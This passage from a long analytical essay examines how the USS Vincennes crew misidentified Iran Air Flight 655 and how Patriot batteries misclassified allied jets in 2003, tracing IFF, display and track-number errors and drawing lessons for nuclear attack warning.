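# Misidentified tracks in automated air defense and what they teach about nuclear attack warning

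## The two cases and the terms needed to follow them

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Army crews of the Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Vincennes crew had mistaken the airliner for an attacking fighter, and the Patriot crews had mistaken the jets for incoming missiles.

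Errors of this kind may help us understand how officers could misjudge a warning of nuclear attack, since those officers must also decide within minutes, from sensor data, whether a missile is really on its way. Every such warning so far has been false, and a mistake could start a nuclear war.

Neither Patriot nor Aegis, the combat system on Vincennes, used machine learning. Their computers followed rules that engineers had written. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 445*, on the F/A-18 shootdown, lists Patriot as an AI system, which is true only if "AI" covers any automated sorting of data. Accounts of the two cases often miss that the computer on Vincennes held correct data about the airliner, which the crew did not use, whereas in 2003 the Patriot system itself produced the wrong classification and the crews acted on it. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reconstructs a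 more recent error, in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet after tracks were falsely identified as cruise missiles.

### From a radar echo to a decision to fire

A radar sends out pulses of radio energy and picks up the echoes. The delay of an echo gives the object's distance, and the direction of the beam gives its bearing and height. A single echo is weak evidence of an object, so the computer waits until several in a row fit the path of one moving object before it opens a track, a running record of that object's position, speed, altitude and identity. Each track has a track number (TN), which crews use to refer to the object on displays, data links and voice circuits. Because the number belongs to the track rather than the aircraft, it can change during a flight. *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty,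 1988), the official US inquiry, shows that Vincennes reported the airliner over its data link first as TN 4474 and soon afterwards as TN 4131.

Radar is much better at showing where something is than what it is. The radar operators on Vincennes could not even tell a large aircraft from a small one, as Fogarty noted. Air defense crews therefore rely heavily on IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. Crews say that the aircraft "squawks" the code. Four modes matter here:

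- Mode I is an unencrypted military code, which all coalition aircraft used in Iraq in 2003.
- Mode II is military.
- Mode III serves civilian and military aircraft alike.
- Mode IV is encrypted and military.

A valid Mode IV reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a transponder can fail or a pilot can switch it off. The open codes can also mislead. Crews on US ships in the Gulf had detected Iranian military aircraft transmitting Modes I, II and III and sometimes following commercial air routes.

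An IFF answer is useful only when it is linked to the right track. Correlation is the decision that two pieces of sensor data, such as a radar echo and an IFF answer, belong to the same object. The main command computer on Vincennes made that decision automatically, so every IFF code in its files was linked to a track number. The crew also had a separate IFF read-out, the remote control indicator, which could show codes that were not linked to a track. Sensor fusion combines correlated data from several sensors into one picture. A wrong correlation is especially harmful here because the stray data look like extra evidence about the track.

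Classification means assigning a track to a type, such as airliner, fighter or ballistic missile. On Aegis, people did this. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in endorsing Fogarty's report that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, and that this remained "a matter for human judgment". When Flight 655 crossed the coast, an operator labeled it "unknown, assumed enemy", and people made every later change to that label. A Patriot computer classified tracks itself by comparing their flight paths and other features with criteria in its program, then showed the crew a symbol for each track's type. According to the US Army's *FM 44-100-2*, operators can set a Patriot-era command system to classify, correlate and display tracks automatically, while "allowing for human intervention in the process if necessary".

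The decision to fire comes last. On Vincennes, that decision belonged to the captain, William Rogers. An identification supervisor watched the IFF codes, a tactical information coordinator updated the air picture, and a senior air defense officer with the call sign Golf Whiskey passed their reports to Rogers with advice. Rogers also sought the agreement of Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded US forces in the Gulf from a ship at Bahrain. Less had no usable live data link, so he could not check what Vincennes told him. A Patriot battery normally answers to a battalion headquarters, but the rules in 2003 let its crew fire on their own authority in self-defense. In all three shootdowns, a person rather than a computer gave the order to fire.

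### Vincennes, 3 July 1988

Aegis links a powerful radar, the SPY-1, to computers that keep the tracks and to consoles and screens that display them. Crowe listed its strengths as long range, fast reaction, the capacity to follow many targets at once and the automatic sharing of data with other ships. Four large screens, each 42 inches square, gave the captain and senior officers the overall picture. The screens could not show altitude in real time, so anyone who needed it had to check a small read-out on a console. The Navy had designed its tools for telling friend from foe mainly for use on the open ocean. In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history office, writes that the Secretary of Defense sent Vincennes into the narrow waters of the Gulf over the objection of the Navy's chief. Crowe defended the choice on the grounds that Iran had Silkworm anti-ship missiles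 on the coast and no US ship could deal with them better.

The day began with a fight on the surface. At about 0330Z (Z marks coordinated universal time), the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery saw armed Iranian boats approach a Pakistani merchant ship, and the cruiser Vincennes later came north in support. At 0615Z Vincennes's helicopter reported fire from one group of boats. The two ships closed in and opened fire at 0643Z. Cox writes that in doing so they crossed into Iranian territorial waters against standing orders, and that Less did not know about the crossing when he approved the attack.

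Flight 655 took off at 0647Z, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that the Iranian military shared with civilian airlines. The table follows Fogarty's timeline, which analysts built from the ship's data tapes, log entries and testimony. Distances are in nautical miles.

| Time | What the ship's computer held | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 0647Z | New track at 47 miles, squawking Mode III | Continued the gun battle with the boats |
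| 0649Z | About 40 miles, 4,000 feet | Began radio warnings to the aircraft |
| 0650Z | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | Reported a possible F-14 fighter after a false Mode II reading |
| 0651Z | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Told Less they would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away |
| 0652Z | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | Held fire and repeated the warnings |
| 0653Z | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Heard reports that the aircraft was descending; Rogers decided to engage |
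| 0654Z | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | Fired two missiles, which hit at 8 miles and 13,500 feet |

At 0651Z Less had agreed to the plan but told Vincennes to warn the aircraft first. Fogarty counted five warnings on the military distress frequency and four on the civilian one. Cox counts seven on the military frequency, three on the civilian one, and none on air traffic control frequencies. The airliner never replied. It was in contact with controllers during a busy climb, and Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to the distress channel.

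Seven minutes and 8 seconds passed between first detection and impact. Fogarty estimated that Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between first learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and the boats took up much of that time. At 0650Z one of the ship's two guns jammed. The crew put the rudder hard over at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the command center.

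The tapes are strong evidence of what data the computer held. A senior analyst called the data as good as any the team had worked with, and crew members on the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, also remembered a climbing aircraft with a civilian code. The tapes are much weaker evidence of what the senior officers saw, because analysts could not recover what Rogers and Golf Whiskey did at their consoles. The inquiry had to rely on witnesses' memories for that, and several witnesses remembered things that contradicted the tapes.

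The crew's mistaken beliefs about the aircraft also became the first public account. In July Crowe announced that it had been diving, that it was outside its usual air corridor, that it was flying at more than 500 miles an hour, and that it had given electronic signs of being an F-14. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared these statements with the inquiry's findings, and all four were wrong.

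Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct by anyone in the Navy and recommended no discipline. He held that Iran shared the responsibility because it had let an airliner fly into a gunfight. Crowe gave Iran the principal blame. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, the headquarters for the region, issued one letter of censure, to the officer serving as Golf Whiskey, for passing on reports without checking them. Crowe advised against the letter, and the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn. Rogers later received the Legion of Merit. But Cox reports that other captains on the scene, who had correctly judged the aircraft to be an airliner, thought Rogers's aggressiveness had created the emergency. Cox also reports that the first public version of the inquiry left out the ship's position in Iranian waters.

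The inquiry found, though, that Aegis had worked as designed, and Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if the system's data had been his only source of information.

### Patriot in Iraq, March and April 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and at other missiles. A 1987 US Army field manual called it the Army's "first fully automated, software-driven" air defense weapon. Its single radar searches the sky, detects and classifies targets, tracks them and guides the interceptors. An older system needed nine radars to do this. Crews can identify targets by hand or leave identification to the computer, and they can choose an automatic or a semiautomatic mode for engagements. In the 2003 Iraq war, their job was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, noted that Patriot had no assigned role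 against aircraft, but that its crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home on a radar's emissions. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight clear successes and one probable one. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reported that they held fire on six more because of where the computer predicted those missiles would land.

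Three cases of fratricide, the military term for a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces, occurred in the same weeks. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes the first, the downing of the Tornado. At 0248 local time on 23 March, the aircraft was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait and had just begun its descent. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried the track by IFF and got no answer. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet and killed the pilot and the navigator.

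A day later, a US F-16 fired an anti-radiation missile at a Patriot battery about 30 miles south of Najaf after the battery's radar had locked on to the jet. The Defense Science Board found that the pilot's side had mistaken the battery for an enemy one. The missile damaged the radar, but there were no reported casualties, according to AP.

On 2 April two F/A-18s passed near Karbala in central Iraq on their way back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. One Patriot battery mistook Lieutenant Nathan White's jet for an Iraqi missile and reported it to its command center, which marked the flight path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes the official summary, according to which the matching reports made the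 operators "increasingly confident" that they all saw the same hostile missile. The command center ordered two missiles fired, and White died.

Nobody was punished for either shootdown, but the two governments explained the loss of the Tornado differently. US Central Command attributed the misidentification to a failure of the Tornado's transponder. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that the command's inquiry found the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules and without negligence. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules and that the transponder had probably failed, but it also faulted the rules themselves. Its list of contributory factors begins with the criteria Patriot used to classify anti-radiation missiles, followed by the rules of engagement, the crew's training,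 the battery's poor communications and the planning of air routes. The British list is more useful because a broken transponder explains why the Tornado did not answer, but not why a computer and its crew mistook a silent aircraft for a missile.

Less is public about the F/A-18 case. Central Command took more than 20 months to release a summary, which, according to The Washington Post, did not explain how the operators mistook the plane's radar profile for that of a faster missile. The Defense Science Board's full report remains classified, and even its task force, which heard from the Army, the Air Force and the manufacturer, said the data were often insufficient to establish exact causes.

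## How an airliner came to be labelled a fighter

Flight 655 was labelled "unknown, assumed enemy" before anyone on Vincennes had a reason to suspect it. Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air*, the fuller release of the inquiry's report, records that the US task force in the Gulf had ordered its crews to give this label to every track that originated in Iran. The order covered all ten civilian flights due to leave Bandar Abbas that day. The label therefore showed only where an aircraft came from, and it did not permit a crew to fire. Under the rules of engagement, a crew needed positive identification before declaring an aircraft hostile and engaging it, unless the aircraft committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent.

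Within about three minutes the crew had replaced this default with "F-14". The new label had two sources, one of them still unclear. Several people in the command center remembered a voice on an internal circuit reporting F-14s at about the time of takeoff. They believed it came from the ship's signals intelligence room, but the operator there denied making any such report. The tactical information coordinator remembered hearing "possible F-4", an older fighter. Fogarty thought the alarm probably had come from that room. Crist thought this hardly mattered, because a few minutes later the crew got an IFF reading that they took as an authoritative identification.

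### The stray IFF reply

The reading came from the remote control indicator, a separate IFF read-out beside the identification supervisor's console. IFF replies travel at the speed of light, so the delay between query and reply gives the transponder's distance. A reply from 47 nautical miles arrives about 580 millionths of a second after the query, and one from 40 nautical miles in just under 500. The read-out displayed only replies whose delay fell within a set window, called the range gate.

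As Flight 655 left the runway, the supervisor "hooked" it, selecting its track so that its data appeared on the console, and set the range gate on the Bandar Abbas area. The track stayed hooked for almost 90 seconds. The hook moved with the aircraft, but the gate did not, because an operator had to move it by hand. As the symbol on the screen moved toward the ship, the read-out still accepted replies only from around the airfield. The airliner was flying almost straight at Vincennes on a constant bearing, with the airfield behind it on the same line, so an operator could not use direction to tell the airliner's replies from those coming from the airfield.

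An aircraft parked 47 miles away would normally be below the ship's horizon, but on 3 July layers of air near the sea were bending radio waves along the surface, an effect called ducting. The US military's Joint Electronic Warfare Center used the ship's weather readings to identify a strong duct reaching up to about 485 feet, which greatly extended the range of IFF signals. The ship's own radar data confirmed the ducting. A military transponder at the airfield could therefore have answered the query, and its code would have appeared on the read-out while the supervisor had the airliner hooked. The supervisor reported Mode II-1100, a code used by Iranian F-14s according to the ship's intelligence.

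The tapes show the hook and how long it lasted, but they contain no Mode II reply for this track, so the evidence that anyone received one is testimony. The supervisor and two other people remembered seeing 1100, and another operator remembered a Mode II reading when the aircraft was at 20 miles, about two minutes after the supervisor's report. Their memory for codes was poor. The supervisor, for example, recalled the airliner's civilian code as 6675, when it was 6760. The timing doesn't quite fit either, since the timeline puts the supervisor's report at 0650Z, shortly after the 90 seconds would have ended, though Fogarty had to estimate some of the times.

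The military code has other possible explanations. An Iranian C-130 transport that took off just as the missiles left the ship was transmitting Mode I-11, which an operator might misread as Mode II-1100. A later check of the IFF antenna found that one of the 16 phase shifters that steer its beam gave no power and another was slightly weak. Faults like these could let in an occasional reply from outside the main beam. Crist said the code could plausibly have come from a transponder on the ground but that nobody could verify this, while Cox accepts it. The ground transponder remains the best explanation, because it accounts for a military code that appeared briefly and then vanished as the airliner moved away from the airfield.

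The main computer was also interrogating the aircraft, but it got a different result. Once a minute, it queried air tracks beyond five miles on Modes I, II and III and for altitude. Flight 655 had several chances to reply on Mode II but sent only Mode III-6760. It almost certainly could not have sent a Mode II reply, because Airbus had never delivered an airliner with Mode II equipment.

The stray reply stayed out of the fused track because the computer, unlike the read-out, kept only codes that it could link to a track number. A parked aircraft had no track, so the computer probably had no record to link its reply to. The computer's correlation was correct, but the supervisor wrongly matched a code on one display to a symbol on another.

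Fogarty recommended that the Navy find a way to make the gate follow the hooked track, and that it review how it trained operators to use the read-out. Crowe supported the technical improvements, and the Secretary of Defense approved the report for action on 19 August 1988. The approval committed the Navy to looking for a method, but papers from that month are too early to show whether it installed one. The change would have been only a partial remedy, because for the first few seconds after takeoff the airliner and any aircraft parked at the airfield were at nearly the same distance and bearing, and no gate could have separated them.

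### How a reading became an identity

The supervisor reported a possible F-14, with Mode II-1100, to "all stations" on an internal voice circuit. The ship's doctrine reserved that circuit for senior coordinators, but many other operators had joined it that morning, so much of the air defense team heard the report at once. The circuit was so crowded that people struggled to get information across, and they did not always follow the standard procedure for calling one another.

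The tactical information coordinator then queried the aircraft again and got only a Mode III code. This was the right check, and it did not confirm the Mode II reading. But Iranian military aircraft were known to send both modes, and Cox writes that the ship's anti-air warfare coordinator accepted the Mode II reading for that reason. The tactical information coordinator passed the track on by radio as "Astro", the code word for an F-14, and another operator typed an F-14 tag next to the symbol on a large screen. A tag could hold only 24 characters, which left little room to explain the identification. Anyone who looked at the screen after that saw an F-14, with no sign that the label rested on a single reading that nobody had been able to repeat.

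The recorded radio warnings show how quickly the doubt disappeared. On the military distress frequency, the ship addressed an "unidentified Iranian aircraft" at 0649Z, an "Iranian fighter" at 0651Z and an "Iranian F-14" at 0652Z. On the civilian frequency, however, it told the same aircraft "Your identity is not known" at 0651Z and was still calling it an "unknown aircraft" at 0652Z.

An airline pilot who heard a warning addressed to an Iranian fighter would have had no reason to think it was meant for him. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *vincennes case study*, the Navy later told the International Civil Aviation Organization that only one warning was unmistakably meant for the airliner. USS Sides sent it about 40 seconds before the launch, and it included the airliner's transponder code. The crew on Vincennes treated silence as a sign of hostility, so labelling the airliner a fighter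 could help cause the silence that seemed to confirm the label. The effect may have been small on this flight, because the pilot was probably not monitoring the distress frequencies.

Golf Whiskey, the officer advising Rogers on air defense, heard the identification supervisor and the tactical information coordinator both call the aircraft an F-14. Crist found that Golf Whiskey accepted their reports as confirmation without question. But the coordinator's own query had produced no military code, so both reports rested largely on the same reading. Golf Whiskey also treated the lack of any contradiction from the signals intelligence room as evidence for an F-14, although many of the crew believed the identification had come from that room.

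Golf Whiskey's first report to Rogers about the aircraft was that an F-14 was closing on the ship and not answering. Rogers was busy with the gunboats, and his own display was set to follow them. Because the information reached him as a conclusion, he never had to weigh an odd reading on a secondary instrument.

### Signs that it was an airliner

Several things the crew knew, or could have checked, suggested that the track was an airliner, most directly the flight schedule. The task force had not sent its ships airline times until 28 June. That day's message listed Flight 655 as leaving Bandar Abbas at 0620Z on Tuesdays and Sundays, and 3 July was a Sunday. The identification supervisor looked at the schedule when the track appeared but did not find the flight. Cox says the darkness of the command center, the time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the flight's late departure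 all contributed.

Crowe counted the 27-minute delay among the things that made the aircraft look suspicious. But late departures are ordinary, and the next scheduled civilian departure was more than two hours after Flight 655 took off. It would have helped to know whether the 0620Z flight had already left, but the crew had no quick way to find out. US ships in the Gulf each had only one VHF radio, which they kept tuned to the civilian distress frequency, and changing its preset channels could take more than an hour.

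The aircraft's position in the air corridor should also have been treated as evidence that it was an airliner. The corridor was 20 miles wide near Bandar Abbas, and Flight 655 was about 3.4 miles from its center when the missiles hit. The large screen in front of Golf Whiskey showed the corridor as a line with no width, so an aircraft well inside it could look as though it had strayed. Rogers knew from experience that airliners usually kept close to the centerline, and he treated the offset as unusual. In the final minutes Golf Whiskey told Rogers, as a fact, that the aircraft had veered off its flight path to attack. Crowe considered the corridor a side issue, since such routes covered more than half of the Gulf and an attacker might well choose to fly in one.

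At 0651Z an officer who saw the aircraft slowly climbing jumped up and correctly called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, to Rogers and Golf Whiskey. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it, but the F-14 label stayed in use, and warnings sent on the military frequency in the next minute still addressed a fighter. The suggestion was only a spoken remark to two busy people, while the label was on the screen and in the radio traffic. Crowe later recommended that crews formalize how they designate targets when airliners are nearby, which might at least have forced someone to choose between the two identities.

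Vincennes also detected no radar signals from an F-14. The fighter carries a powerful radar, the ship had a receiver for detecting such signals, and the ducting would have made them easier to pick up. According to Crist, Rogers held fire when the aircraft reached 20 miles because of this lack of signals. The identification did not change, because an F-14 can fly with its radar off, which crews call "cold nose". Detecting the airliner's weather radar might have settled the matter, but its beam was narrow and pointed upward during the climb, and none of the three US ships nearby picked it up.

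These objections are correct that a fighter can fly in an airway, use a civilian code and keep its radar off, but such behavior can still make it less likely that the aircraft is a fighter. Suppose one attacking F-14 in three kept its radar off (the figure is invented), while an airliner never emits a fighter's radar signal. The absence of that signal should then cut the odds that the aircraft is an F-14 to a third of what they were. The crew seem to have recognized that an F-14 could behave this way without asking how much more often an airliner would.

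The task force's standing instructions encouraged this by warning that the most serious threat was a suicide attack, probably by a craft behaving "in a 'normal' manner up to the point of attack". Read literally, the warning meant that no amount of normal behavior could clear an aircraft. But abnormal behavior still counted against it, so the airliner drew suspicion for being a few miles from the corridor's centerline and got almost no credit for being inside the corridor.

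### Whether the label mattered

In endorsing Fogarty's report, Crowe argued that the F-14 label had probably made no difference. Without it, he said, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile". The team would probably have acted the same way in the time available, and Rogers would have had to treat the aircraft as he would an F-14. Crowe dismissed the Mode II reading on similar grounds, because an attacker can send a civilian code or none. Iranian F-4s that threatened US forces on 18 April had sent none all day.

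This argument has some merit. Vincennes began its warnings at 0649Z, before the Mode II report. Fogarty also thought that any aircraft approaching a US ship could be considered a threat unless someone had identified it by eye, and Vincennes had no fighters overhead to do that. The aircraft was approaching, was not answering, and had come from an airfield that Iranian fighters used.

But in practice crews did not treat every "assumed enemy" alike, and they could evidently tell most airliners from threats despite the order. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft 150 times, and only two of those challenges were to airliners. Flight 655 flew twice a week, and the order gave it the same default label each time.

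On 3 July, the label also influenced the decision to engage. When Less explained why he had agreed to the engagement, he first cited Vincennes's identification of an F-14. Fogarty listed 16 considerations behind Rogers's decision, and three of them concerned F-14s: the code they used, the weapons they could carry and their ability to fly with their radar off. Without the label, the aircraft's lack of radar emissions would have been much harder to explain away.

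Another problem is that Crowe considered the errors one at a time, finding that none was likely to have changed the outcome by itself. This method assumes that the errors were separate, but Crist believed that one had led to another. He thought the tactical information coordinator's certainty that the aircraft was an F-14 was a likely cause of the false reports that it was descending, and that the last of those reports may have been pivotal. If Crist was right, removing the label might also have removed the altitude error.

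Crowe's argument is therefore a better defense of Rogers's right to fire than a prediction of what he would have done. Nobody can know whether Rogers would have fired on a track marked only "unknown", but the fighter label probably made him more likely to fire. If Crowe was right, the decisive mistake was the order to mark everything leaving Iran as an assumed enemy, which came before the supervisor saw any code. Crist directed the task force to correct that order.

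## Why a climbing aircraft was reported as descending

Less than half a minute before he decided to fire, Rogers began to hear reports that the aircraft was descending. It was still climbing, as it had been since takeoff. Crowe called this "by far the most puzzling mistake" of the day, and Fogarty's team never fully explained it.

The evidence for the climb is very strong. The ship's radar measured a steady rise to 13,500 feet at impact. The airliner's transponder also sent its own altitude reading, which was 12,900 feet three seconds before impact. When the aircraft was 12 miles away, the tapes showed it at about 12,000 feet, climbing, at 380 knots. But the identification supervisor remembered that in the last minute it was at about 7,800 feet, descending, at 445 knots, and a written report from Vincennes later that day gave the same figures.

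Fogarty set the crew's recollections beside the tapes. The table gives a selection.

| Distance from Vincennes | Altitude on the tapes (feet) | Altitudes crew members recalled (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 miles | 8,400 | 12,000 |
| 22 miles | 9,200 | 10,300 |
| 20 miles | 10,000 | 9,000 and 10,500 |
| 15 miles | 11,000 | 7,700, 7,800 and 11,000 |
| 10 miles | 12,950 | 7,800 and 10,000 |
| 8 miles (impact) | 13,500 | 7,000 (two people) and 7,800 |

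Most recollections of the aircraft's altitude are roughly right until it came within about 20 miles. The altitudes given in the radio warnings, which are better evidence than memory, were also right, rising from 4,000 feet at 0649Z to 10,000 feet at 0652Z. Operators were reading rising altitudes aloud until about two minutes before the launch, in the same noisy room and during the same gun battle, so any explanation of the error has to account for why it appeared so late.

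### Altitude was missing from the main display

The four large screens could not show altitude, so the crew relied on small console read-outs. These showed an aircraft's current altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. To find that out, a crew member had to remember one reading and compare it with a later one. If either reading was wrong or came from another track, a climbing aircraft could appear to be descending.

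This gap was serious because Fogarty considered altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft meant no harm. Rogers did not normally use his own read-out because he thought the operators were better trained to read one. Golf Whiskey had a read-out directly in front of him, and Crist wrote that a quick look at it would have shown the altitude increasing.

Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider letting crews display altitude on the large screens. Crowe wanted the Navy to look at also showing a word such as "ascending" or "descending". Crowe's idea was better because, with only a number, people would still have had to remember the previous altitude to tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

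The display problem helps explain why nobody noticed the error. It does not explain where the false altitudes came from.

### Scenario fulfillment

Fogarty turned to the Navy's medical corps because the witnesses and the tapes disagreed so badly. A psychiatrist and a physiologist arrived in Bahrain after the hearings closed on 19 July, and Fogarty signed his report on 28 July. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", which means unconsciously distorting incoming data to fit a situation one already expects.

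Their argument concerned the tactical information coordinator, the main source of the reports of descent. He had no doubt that the aircraft was an F-14 heading for the ship and ignoring its warnings, and a person that certain may reject numbers that do not fit and perceive ones that do. He was also tired and under great strain. He testified that he took "every open shot" on the voice circuit because he feared the commanders would forget the aircraft while they fought the boats, and toward the end he was reportedly yelling. Crist found their explanation the most reasonable, since the coordinator's own read-out would have shown the opposite of what he was reporting.

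Fogarty's claim was more modest than later accounts suggest. He listed scenario fulfillment as an opinion, not a finding of fact, and wrote that stress and unconscious distortion "may have played a major role". He applied the idea of a preconceived scenario to the coordinator, not to the whole crew. He thought others accepted the coordinator's reports partly because the coordinator saw the officer in charge of the ship's air defense team as weak and inexperienced and had taken the lead. His report also includes simpler explanations for the false altitudes.

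Rogers rejected the idea. In an account quoted in Roberts's *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (1992), he describes asking the medical team how five people at five consoles could have seen something the data did not support. The team replied that expectation can certainly lead people to misread data, but that it was "highly implausible" that five or more experienced people would all share the same distortion. By Roberts's dates, the team spent three days with the crew in early August, after Fogarty had signed his report. If this was the same team, as Roberts writes, it had offered its diagnosis before studying the crew at length.

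The objection is weaker than it sounds because it assumes that five people each saw a descent for themselves. Crowe noted that three others supported the coordinator's belief, but that it was unclear whether they had reached it independently. All of them worked in one room, and many were listening to the same crowded circuit. One operator recalled only hearing that the aircraft had dropped. A single false report, repeated loudly, could have led several people to sincerely report a descent.

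Not everyone believed the aircraft was descending. The U.S. Naval Institute case study identifies the officer who called out "possible COMAIR" as Lieutenant William Montford, who was standing right behind Rogers. Montford testified that he never saw any sign of a descent.

A more serious problem is that scenario fulfillment explains so little about the numbers. We might expect from it that a crew waiting for an attack would report a dive, but it doesn't explain the figures of 7,800 feet or 445 knots. It also doesn't show whether the coordinator misread the altitude, misremembered it or never looked.

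### Range mistaken for altitude

One of Fogarty's simpler explanations was that someone confused range with altitude. The coordinator might have called out only the range, which others took for the altitude, or might have misread the console and swapped the two numbers.

Someone could easily have mistaken range for altitude at that point in the flight. When the aircraft was 12 miles away, its altitude was about 12,000 feet. From then on, the range fell while the altitude rose. Someone who took "eleven, ten, nine" for thousands of feet would have believed that the aircraft was losing 1,000 feet per mile. According to Crist, the coordinator reported that same rate of descent. The coordinator also remembered the aircraft being at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away.

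The match is close enough to make this the best explanation for the coordinator's reports. It would also explain why the error came so late, because nobody would have confused an earlier range of 30 miles with an altitude of 7,000 feet. Since the coordinator believed the aircraft was descending, a misread console is more likely than a misheard call. Expectation may still have mattered, because someone waiting for an attack had less reason to question a falling number.

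The figure of 7,800 feet probably has a different source. Fogarty found that the airliner passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell toward the water. He concluded that the air control supervisor had remembered this reading as the altitude at impact. Four or five other people gave figures close to 7,800 feet, and one crew member recalled hearing the number after the shot. The figure then appeared in the ship's written report. The investigators did not begin interviewing the crew until 6 July, so crew members had plenty of time to absorb one person's number into their own memories.

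The speed is harder to explain. Two people remembered speeds of about 445 and 450 knots, but the tapes show that the airliner never exceeded 385 knots before the missiles hit. Confusing range with altitude could not have added 60 knots.

### One track number, two aircraft

A US Navy jet over the Gulf of Oman was flying at about the remembered speed and briefly had the airliner's old track number. Rogers came to believe that this had misled his crew, and he explained how in interviews with Kristen Dotterway, an Air Force captain studying at the Naval Postgraduate School. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992) describes the sequence.

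Each ship on a data link assigns track numbers (TNs) from its own block, so that two ships do not give the same number to different objects. Vincennes had 4400 to 4576, and the frigate Sides had 3400 to 3576. Both ships detected the airliner soon after takeoff. Vincennes assigned it TN 4474. Sides reported it under two numbers from outside its own block, first TN 4130 and then, after briefly dropping off the link, TN 4131.

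The Aegis computer on Vincennes correctly identified TN 4474 and TN 4131 as the same aircraft. It automatically kept 4131 and released 4474 for later use. The operators received no message that the number had changed.

Meanwhile the destroyer Spruance, outside the Gulf, gave the number 4474 to an A-6 attack jet that was descending and gaining speed. The British warship Manchester then joined the link Vincennes was using and brought the A-6's track with it. When the airliner was about 20 miles away, Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" An operator typed the number on a keypad instead of selecting the airliner's symbol. The answer was that the aircraft was at 12,000 feet, descending, and flying at 459 knots.

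According to Fogarty's timeline, an operator hooked TN 4474 for five seconds at 0652Z. By then the number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles to the southeast, flying at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Four minutes earlier, the operator at the same console had been following the airliner as TN 4474, so this operator quite likely meant to select the airliner but selected the other aircraft.

Fogarty nevertheless wrote that no "track crossover problem" had occurred on the data link, because TN 4131 never referred to two objects during the engagement. That finding concerns whether two objects shared the airliner's new number at the same time. Rogers's account depends on the old number, TN 4474, which belonged first to the airliner and then to another aircraft. Fogarty's finding does not rule out this reuse, and his own timeline shows that it happened. Rogers said his side had briefed the investigators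 on the track numbers, but Roberts found no evidence that the investigators used this material in their report.

The tapes cannot show whether the reused track number misled Rogers. The ship did not record its internal voice circuits, so his question and the answer are known only from memory. Fogarty concluded that the altitudes Rogers heard on the main command circuit were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. If so, Rogers did not hear a false report on that circuit at 20 miles. But this conclusion must also depend partly on what witnesses remembered.

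Timing is another difficulty. TN 4474 disappeared from the system 40 seconds after the operator hooked it, by about 0653:45Z at the latest. Crowe put the last correct altitude report at 0653:45Z and the coordinator's false reports after it, so nobody could have been reading the A-6's altitude under that number when the false reports began. The coordinator, who did most to spread them, also remembered the airliner's number changing to 4131 while the plane was still more than 30 miles away, and so probably knew the right number.

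The U.S. Naval Institute case study objects that Rogers had announced his intention to fire before the aircraft reached 20 miles, so a number that reappeared at 20 miles could not have prompted him. That is true of his first decision, but he then held fire for more than a minute, and a false report could have influenced his final one. The case study also notes that Rogers's book puts the other aircraft 180 miles away, while the timeline puts it 110 miles away.

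The reused number may have had a smaller effect. One operator remembered the airliner at 12,000 feet when it was 25 miles away, but the tapes show it at 8,400. The other aircraft was at 11,900 feet at about that time. Someone who mistook 12,000 feet for the airliner's altitude, then read its true altitude of 10,000 feet at 20 miles, would have seen a drop of 2,000 feet. The same operator remembered the descent beginning between 25 and 20 miles. The reused number could have created the first impression of a descent, which the coordinator's later mistake seemed to confirm. No recording proves this, but it fits the times better than the idea that the whole crew was watching the A-6.

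Cox tells the story of Rogers's question as fact. In his version, Rogers was told that TN 4474 was descending at 450 knots, which was true of a different aircraft from the one he was asking about. Cox's sources include Fogarty's report and a 2012 history, but he offers no new evidence that Rogers asked the question. It does not appear in Fogarty's published timeline, which has many deletions. Cox's account shows that the Navy's own historian now accepts this explanation, but does not make it more certain.

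### Dotterway's statistical comparison

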